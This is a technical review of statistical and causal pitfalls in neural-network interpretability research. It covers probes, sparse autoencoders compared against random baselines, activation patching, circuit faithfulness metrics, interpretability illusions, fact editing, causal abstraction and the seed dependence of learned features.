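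Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones target a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position.

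They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position can't be the whole explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that a network has learned, and they often score an SAE by how well another language model can label its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether those scores would fall if the network had learned nothing.

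They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers;
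- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random. A language model with 70 billion parameters labelled each feature, then used the label to predict whether highlighted words in new passages had activated it. In the largest model they tested, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The trained and random versions were also closer to each other than to the noise version on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. The results held for some of the models with ten times as much training text, and for one of the smaller models with other SAE sizes.

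The noise version shows that the labelling score carries some information, because it drops when a feature has no consistent relation to the text. But a random network keeps such a relation, since it turns the same word into similar activations each time. One feature from a random network responded to the token "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. Another responded to "trainers", whether the word meant sports coaches or shoes. Features like these are easy to label, but a network can produce them without understanding language.

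Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained model, but not in those of the random models. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels well, a difference which the average labelling score did not show.

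The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The January 2026 revision has a title about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average labelling score does not show that an SAE has found learned computations, but they say they are not claiming that SAEs on trained models fail to find any. They tested only one family of models. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that labelling scores did separate trained from random single-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues likewise found a larger gap between trained and random models' scores when the models were small.

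### Trained dictionaries against random ones

A control can also randomise part of the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active on a given input, and a decoder, which holds the direction for each feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. One baseline had fixed random directions in its decoder. Another had them in its encoder, so chance largely determined what activated each feature. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, started with random directions that could move only a limited distance during training.

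They tested these baselines on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 features per SAE. The table gives averages over three runs for one type of SAE. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing score is how accurately a classifier detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature. Guessing would give 0.50. For the editing score, the researchers tried to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language its people speak.

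| | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The probing result is the most damaging. A dictionary of random directions came within three points of a trained one, probably because a few of its tens of thousands of features will track almost any concept by chance. Labelling scores were also nearly the same, averaging 0.88 for the soft-frozen dictionary, the best baseline, and 0.90 for the trained one.

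Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which overstates how well the baselines do. Their summary uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The random decoder is far behind on editing, and only about 30% of features with a random encoder had labelling scores above 0.7. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons does not show that the methods perform equally well.

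The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions substantially. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying that close to any of the starting directions. But a direction can move closer to a feature without reaching it. If it starts at right angles to the feature, it can turn until their similarity is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

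A further experiment partly answers this objection. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which by the same calculation allows a similarity of at most about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. Much of the performance on these tests is therefore possible with little movement away from random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, with 3,200 features packed into 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reproduced 71% of the variation, but three types found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of which were common. The fourth type found 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well even when most of its features are wrong. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on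 SAEs, and suggest that any new design should have to beat the random baselines by a clear margin.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal was associated with the task. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan without correcting for the number of tests.

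The same mistake is easy to make with features. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a correlation with positive sentiment and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. If none of the features is related to sentiment, about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 of them will still pass. If 50 features do track sentiment and all of them pass, the researcher will have about 150 hits, and two thirds will be false. Readers can't tell that most of the hits are false if the paper shows only the ten most striking ones.

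One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here each feature would have to pass at 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, which keeps the chance of any false hit in the whole search below 1%. Weak but real effects may also fail at this threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false hits among the features that pass.

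*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. As a demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and looked for correlations between its activations and the reviewers' opinions. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and found "significant" correlations, which they expect a correction would remove.

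They also trained a probe on the random network, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. No correction for multiple tests will remove a result like that, because the probe really does work. The mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. For such cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher runs the same method on B random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If the count is k, then

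p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p can fall below 0.05 only if the trained network beats them all, which gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on three kinds of published probing result, and the test supported some claims but not others. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The third test was whether a small Pythia model represents where places are on the globe. The model's final layers clearly beat the random versions, even though those versions kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some geographic information.

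BERT may well have learned something about sentiment that this test was too small to confirm. With 20 random networks, a single one that scores well by chance is enough to make the trained network fail the test. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers.

The paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would first specify three things: the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how to measure errors. In the study of GPT-2 small, one could ask what the model would output after various heads were knocked out, allow any subset of heads as an explanation, and measure the difference between the circuit's predictions and the real outputs. The error of an explanation *e* is its average error over the questions:

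L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher would then report how large this error is, how much it varies with the data and settings, and whether other explanations do equally well. Finally, the explanation would have to beat a stated alternative. A random network is one possible alternative, but a partly trained network or one with a single random layer may suit some claims better. Many of these checks are cheap, because they reuse stored activations or require no new training.

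Some researchers would rather fix each method's faults as they appear, but the paper argues that many of these fixes, such as control tasks and random baselines, are statistical remedies that people have reinvented case by case. Its proposal does not apply to exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. It acknowledges that researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, though readers would be able to see the choice. Causal methods also need these checks, because some of them produce explanations for random networks too.

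### What random networks keep

A random network's activations still contain information about its input, even though the network has learned nothing. Suppose a list of activations x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the nonzero entries of z mark the active features and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active features in new directions. Heap and colleagues suggested that this could explain why SAEs do well on random transformers. In simulations, they also found that small random networks could make their input look sparser, but they could not say which effect matters more in real language models.

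The "Stark" feature that an SAE finds in a random network may therefore really be there, as may the sentiment information that a probe finds in a random BERT. If a network consistently gives "awful" and "superb" different activations, a probe can learn to tell bad reviews from good ones. A match with a random network refutes the claim that training produced the result, but not the claim that the activations contain the information. That may be enough for someone who only wants to detect bad reviews.

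An untrained network can also be too weak a control. Its weights differ in size from those of the trained network, which affects the activations at every layer. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights of the trained size resembled the trained model more closely than untrained networks did. A method that distinguishes a trained network only from an untrained one may just be responding to the size of the weights.

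The comparison with random networks also depends on the data. In earlier work on transformers trained to play chess, researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusually easy for a random network, because single words already carry meaning and most words are rare. A useful chess concept, by contrast, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on the relative positions of several pieces.

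## Interventions that change behaviour without revealing the mechanism

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses, so researchers moved from observing activations to changing them. If two runs of a model differ only in the output of one attention head but give different answers, the head's output caused the difference.

When changing part of a model changes its behaviour, it is hard to dispute that the part can affect that behaviour. But researchers usually want to conclude that the same part also produces the behaviour when nobody intervenes, and this inference has gone wrong in several ways.

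### Activation patching step by step

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out which components supply the answer, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head.
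2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If patching an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris", the patched component matters for recalling where landmarks are. The researcher can also patch in the other direction, putting an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run to see whether "Paris" disappears. The two tests can give different results, because a component may be able to produce the answer even though the model can also produce it without that component. Wang and colleagues found an example of this when backup heads made up for the missing Name Mover Heads.

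Researchers can also replace an activation with zero or with its average over many similar prompts. Setting it to zero deletes everything in it, but can also push the model into a state that no real text produces. Using the average disrupts the model less, because it deletes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. In the name-completion task, this removes information about which names appeared but keeps the information that a name should come next.

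When researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, they commonly define its faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score)

A value of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit matches the full model's score, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues got 87% from a simpler version that leaves out the subtractions and divides the circuit's average score gap by the full model's, 3.10/3.56. Both versions give the same result if the fully ablated model favours neither name. If it favoured the correct name by 1.0, the full formula would give 2.10/2.56, or 82%.

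### How the ablation method changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. They identified six choices, including what to replace an activation with, at which tokens, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only its connection to one other component. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same set of choices. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, also criticises most studies for using ad hoc evaluations, which makes progress difficult to measure.

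Miller and colleagues then retested the name-completion circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified it as a set of connections between heads, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. The parts left out of the circuit must therefore normally weaken that preference. This is worrying because ablating connections matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed more closely than ablating heads does.

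The score fell when the researchers ablated at every token position, and also when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

The score also depended on whether researchers averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores the correct name above the incorrect one by 1 on one prompt and by 5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 2 and 4. Dividing the average margins gives 3/3, or 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and dividing prompt by prompt gave substantially higher percentages for their circuit. The score also varied greatly between prompts, so the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual examples.

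Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so there should be no dispute about the correct circuit. For each position in a text, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Replacing its activation with one from another text therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros deletes the position and breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

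An earlier evaluation tested three automatic methods for finding circuits against an answer key of connections that matter under zero ablation, even though the methods themselves replaced activations with those from other inputs. None of them fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that matched the methods' ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on which ablation and score are used. The 87% figure therefore applies to one test, though it is still useful for comparing circuits that were given the same test. A high score also does not show that every part of a circuit is needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which applies statistical tests to published circuits, reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well those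 circuits approximated the model.

### A direction that works only when someone patches it

Patching a whole component is crude if networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. Researchers therefore also patch along a single direction. They measure how far each of two activations extends in that direction, overwrite that one quantity, and leave the rest of the activation alone. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p* is how far an activation extends along it, then patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

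patched activation = activation on B + (p on A − p on B) × **v**

Makelov and colleagues showed that subspace patching can change a model's answer through a direction that plays no part in its normal computation. A two-dimensional example helps show why. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The first, a, depends on the prompt, but no later part of the network uses it. The second, b, determines the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. Prompt A produces the activation (1, 0) and prompt B produces (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both.

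| Direction patched from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| a and b in equal parts | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching a or b alone doesn't change the output, because a has no effect on it and b is the same on both prompts. The mixed direction is **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The activation's component along **v** is 1/√2 on prompt A and −1/√2 on prompt B, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 × **v** = (1, 1) to the activation on B. The prompts differ only in a, but the patch also changes b, giving it a value that no prompt produces, and this changes the output.

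A researcher who saw only the last row of the table might conclude that the network uses the mixed direction to store and act on the difference between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues call this mistaken conclusion an interpretability illusion. They call a "causally disconnected" and b "dormant".

They also built a network with three hidden units that has both an illusory direction and a real one. An input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. When the input is 1, patching in the third unit's value from a run with an input of 5 changes the output to 5. But patching along the sum of the first two units changes the hidden activation to (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although neither of those units normally contributes to the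 output.

The risk of finding an illusory direction is greatest when researchers use optimisation to find directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. Patching along an illusory direction also has this effect, so the training can find one.

Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Some heads in the middle layers produce a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Mover Heads later use it to pick the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its output. An MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, lies between the two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer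 contributes little to the task.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP layer and another in the residual stream, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
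|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that has no influence on the output. Patching the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so DAS can also find directions that the model does use. (No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected from everything after it, so for this comparison they removed the part that the Name Mover Heads do not use.)

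The researchers tested the directions on names, objects and sentence templates that had not appeared in training, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. As a null model, they then replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

The illusion seems to depend little on what the MLP layer learned. The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. If two kinds of prompt differ in the residual stream, the layer's activations will also differ along some of those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a circuit. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead, and checking a direction by more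 than its effect on the model's answer.

### Illusion or discovery?

Several of the researchers behind DAS disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these directions as real features of how networks represent information. They argue that the range of activations a network produces need not line up with the directions that later layers use. Even a faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and if removing that part weakens the effect, this does not prove that the direction is illusory.

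To show this, Wu and colleagues returned to the network with three hidden units and applied the check to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs of 1 and 5, they calculate that patching along this part changes the output to only 1.8, not 5. The faithful direction loses 80% of its effect, so it would fail the check.

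This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining direction to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues mention this and say that it makes matters worse, but here it helps. With the rescaled direction, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, and the third unit passes the check. The illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both candidates reduce to it. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check distinguishes good directions from bad ones, and the argument has to depend on the evidence from GPT-2.

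Wu and colleagues find that evidence weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model switch to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they often see success rates around 85% in their own work with DAS. They read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The 46.7% in the table measures a change in the model's preference, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, if the patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference roughly halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one component that consistently removes half of the preference is important, and three of them would change the answer.

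Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give one landmark's location when asked about another. Because these directions changed the answers, requiring a high success rate would not have ruled them out. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the other answer, and probably would not work on any other fact.

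The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment, patching changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups still dispute whether a direction that matters only under intervention is part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing one of them. They also concede that calling a direction "illusory" depends on treating attention heads and MLP layers as the right units of explanation. In the three-unit network, for example, a different choice of coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

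They think exact cancellation in so many layers is unlikely, and the experiment with random weights supports this view. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answers.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Research on factual knowledge ran into a related problem. Researchers had assumed that locating a fact in a model would show them where to edit the model to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

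They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model loses the answer. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

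tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

The tracing effect has the same form as the faithfulness formula. If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%.

Hase and colleagues edited the facts with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's developers had used average tracing results to choose the layer to edit, layer 6 in GPT-J. If tracing identifies the right place, edits at that layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

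Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may reflect how badly edits work in the last layer. But the main point is that edits worked in almost every layer, including those where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

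Hase and colleagues then tried four other kinds of edit to see whether they could recover the expected connection between tracing results and editing success. The one that came closest imitated causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway. Tracing results were somewhat related to this edit's success, but choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than using the tracing results to pick the layer.

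Makelov and colleagues showed that in a range of GPT-2 XL's layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all its effect. An edit can therefore create a new path to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

This objection applies to treating a successful edit as proof that the researcher found where the fact was stored, as many studies had done. It does not count against ROME as a tool, since an editor is allowed to change the model. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information appears as a model processes a prompt, although it did not help them choose where to edit.

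### Matching any network to any algorithm

Some researchers try to avoid these ambiguities by stating the whole algorithm in advance. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of when an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables and rules, then maps the network's activations to those variables. If the simplification is faithful, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

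For the name-completion task, one variable might record whether the repeated name came first or second, and a rule would output the name in the other position. The researcher takes two sentences with different values for this variable and copies the value from one to the other, first in the algorithm and then, using the map, in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The success rates of 4% and 70% in the dispute over DAS are examples of this measure.

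Early versions of the approach required researchers to guess which activations corresponded to which variables. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a wrong guess could make them miss a structure that was really there. DAS learns the map from activations to variables instead. It considers only linear maps, which in effect rotate the space of activations, although the theory also allows nonlinear ones.

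In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible map, however complicated, and proved that under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. These assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it.

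If every input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can identify which input the network received and calculate the algorithm's variables from that input. After the researcher changes a variable, the reverse map can select an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a calculation that the map performed.

Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps for Pythia language models on the name-completion task. They reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised models and found near-perfect matches for the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In a simpler network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, earlier work with linear maps had found that the first layer was easier to match than later ones. That pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful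 maps.

Most published work uses linear maps, so these results do not overturn it, but they show that its conclusions depend on networks representing the relevant features linearly. A linear map may miss a feature that the network represents non-linearly, while a non-linear map that can find the feature may also match an algorithm that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

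Several approaches can restore some meaning to the match. The strictest requires each variable to correspond to its own group of neurons, but polysemantic neurons make this unrealistic. Allowing any linear map is more flexible and still avoids the result about arbitrary maps. Researchers could also allow non-linear maps and report how complicated they had to be. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as a Pythia model trained, so complexity provides information that accuracy alone does not. This resembles the proposal to score probes by the number of bits they need. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

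Testing the map on new prompts also helps, because it exposes a map that has memorised its training examples, but it would not expose one that has learned to carry out the algorithm itself. A linear map does not guarantee a faithful explanation either, since the illusory direction in GPT-2's MLP layer was linear.

### Causal scrubbing as a stricter test

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test the researcher's account of what the heads in a circuit do, which a faithfulness score does not check.

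A hypothesis about a mechanism implies which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a researcher claims that a head carries only the position of the repeated name. In both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When Alice and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a pen to", the second of the two names is the one repeated. If the claim is right, replacing the head's activation in the first sentence with its activation from the second should leave the answer "Mary" unchanged. If the head also carries the name "John", the swap may disrupt that answer.

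Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a model works by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't change the model's behaviour. Components that play no part, according to the hypothesis, get activations from random inputs. The rest get activations from inputs that match the original in the information each component is supposed to carry. The researcher then measures how much of the model's performance remains. The Redwood team used the method to refine their explanations of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether brackets are balanced.

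The test requires a lot of computation. To check each step separately, the researcher has to treat every route from input to output as its own copy of the network, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each, and a route can pass through any one head in a layer or skip the layer. That gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes, even without counting the MLP layers. Miller and colleagues left this kind of ablation out of their experiments and described it as often intractable in practice.

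Passing the test is also less informative than failing it. If a hypothesis says a component carries everything about the input, the test allows no swaps for that component and so can't detect a mistake there. A good average score can also hide errors that cancel out, when swaps strengthen the correct answer on some prompts and weaken it on others.

The result also depends on the prompts. If the repeated name came second in every test sentence, swapping activations between sentences would never change its position. The test then could not distinguish a head that carries this position from one that carries nothing.

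## Several incompatible explanations of the same network

The term identifiability comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation passes once researchers have fixed the behaviour to explain and the tests to apply.

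Several explanations of a network can all be true if they answer different questions or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted two explanations as incompatible only if they had the same goal and level of detail but described different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### A network small enough to try everything

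Researchers trained a network on exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits reproduced the function perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

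They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. They tested only two algorithms, using interchange intervention, which copies values between runs. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different placements.

A circuit can have several readings because an activation is a continuous number and a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. For another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. Two of its neurons have a high activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when one input is 1, and the lowest when both are 1. To read such a neuron as a gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold, and there are two places to put it:

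| Inputs equal to 1 | Activation | Low threshold: "not both" | High threshold: "neither" | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. In one reading of the network, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", while another reading swaps these roles. Both readings fit the activations, and each uses a single threshold per neuron, so the problem does not depend on the complicated maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

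The counts exaggerate the disagreement. In one of the 24 readings, a later neuron computes "not both OR neither", while in another it copies "not both". The two gates would give different outputs only if "not both" were false and "neither" true, which never happens. The choice of threshold also arises partly because the study allowed only gates as explanations. A researcher who could describe both neurons as tracking how many inputs are 1 would not have to choose a threshold.

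The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

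These are toy networks, and the problem may be milder in language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

### SAE features that depend on the random seed

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can repeat an analysis with a change that shouldn't affect the result and check whether it does.

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the pairs' overall similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same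 partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

Features found with more seeds tended to be easier to label, but some of the unshared ones also had clear meanings. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. Some researchers have hoped that SAEs could list all of a model's features, which might let them verify that the model will never lie. A single SAE cannot provide that list if another seed would have produced other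 meaningful features.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for an older type of SAE, which penalises the total activation of its features, than for the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reported a much more favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When they compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 small, 94% of features had a close match. They used the older type, which helps to explain the difference, and they compared only decoder directions.

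Shared seeds can also make results look more robust than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Larger dictionaries split and merge features

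Agreement between seeds does not show that the features are the right ones. Leask and colleagues' SAEs agreed well across seeds at a given dictionary size, but their features changed when that size changed.

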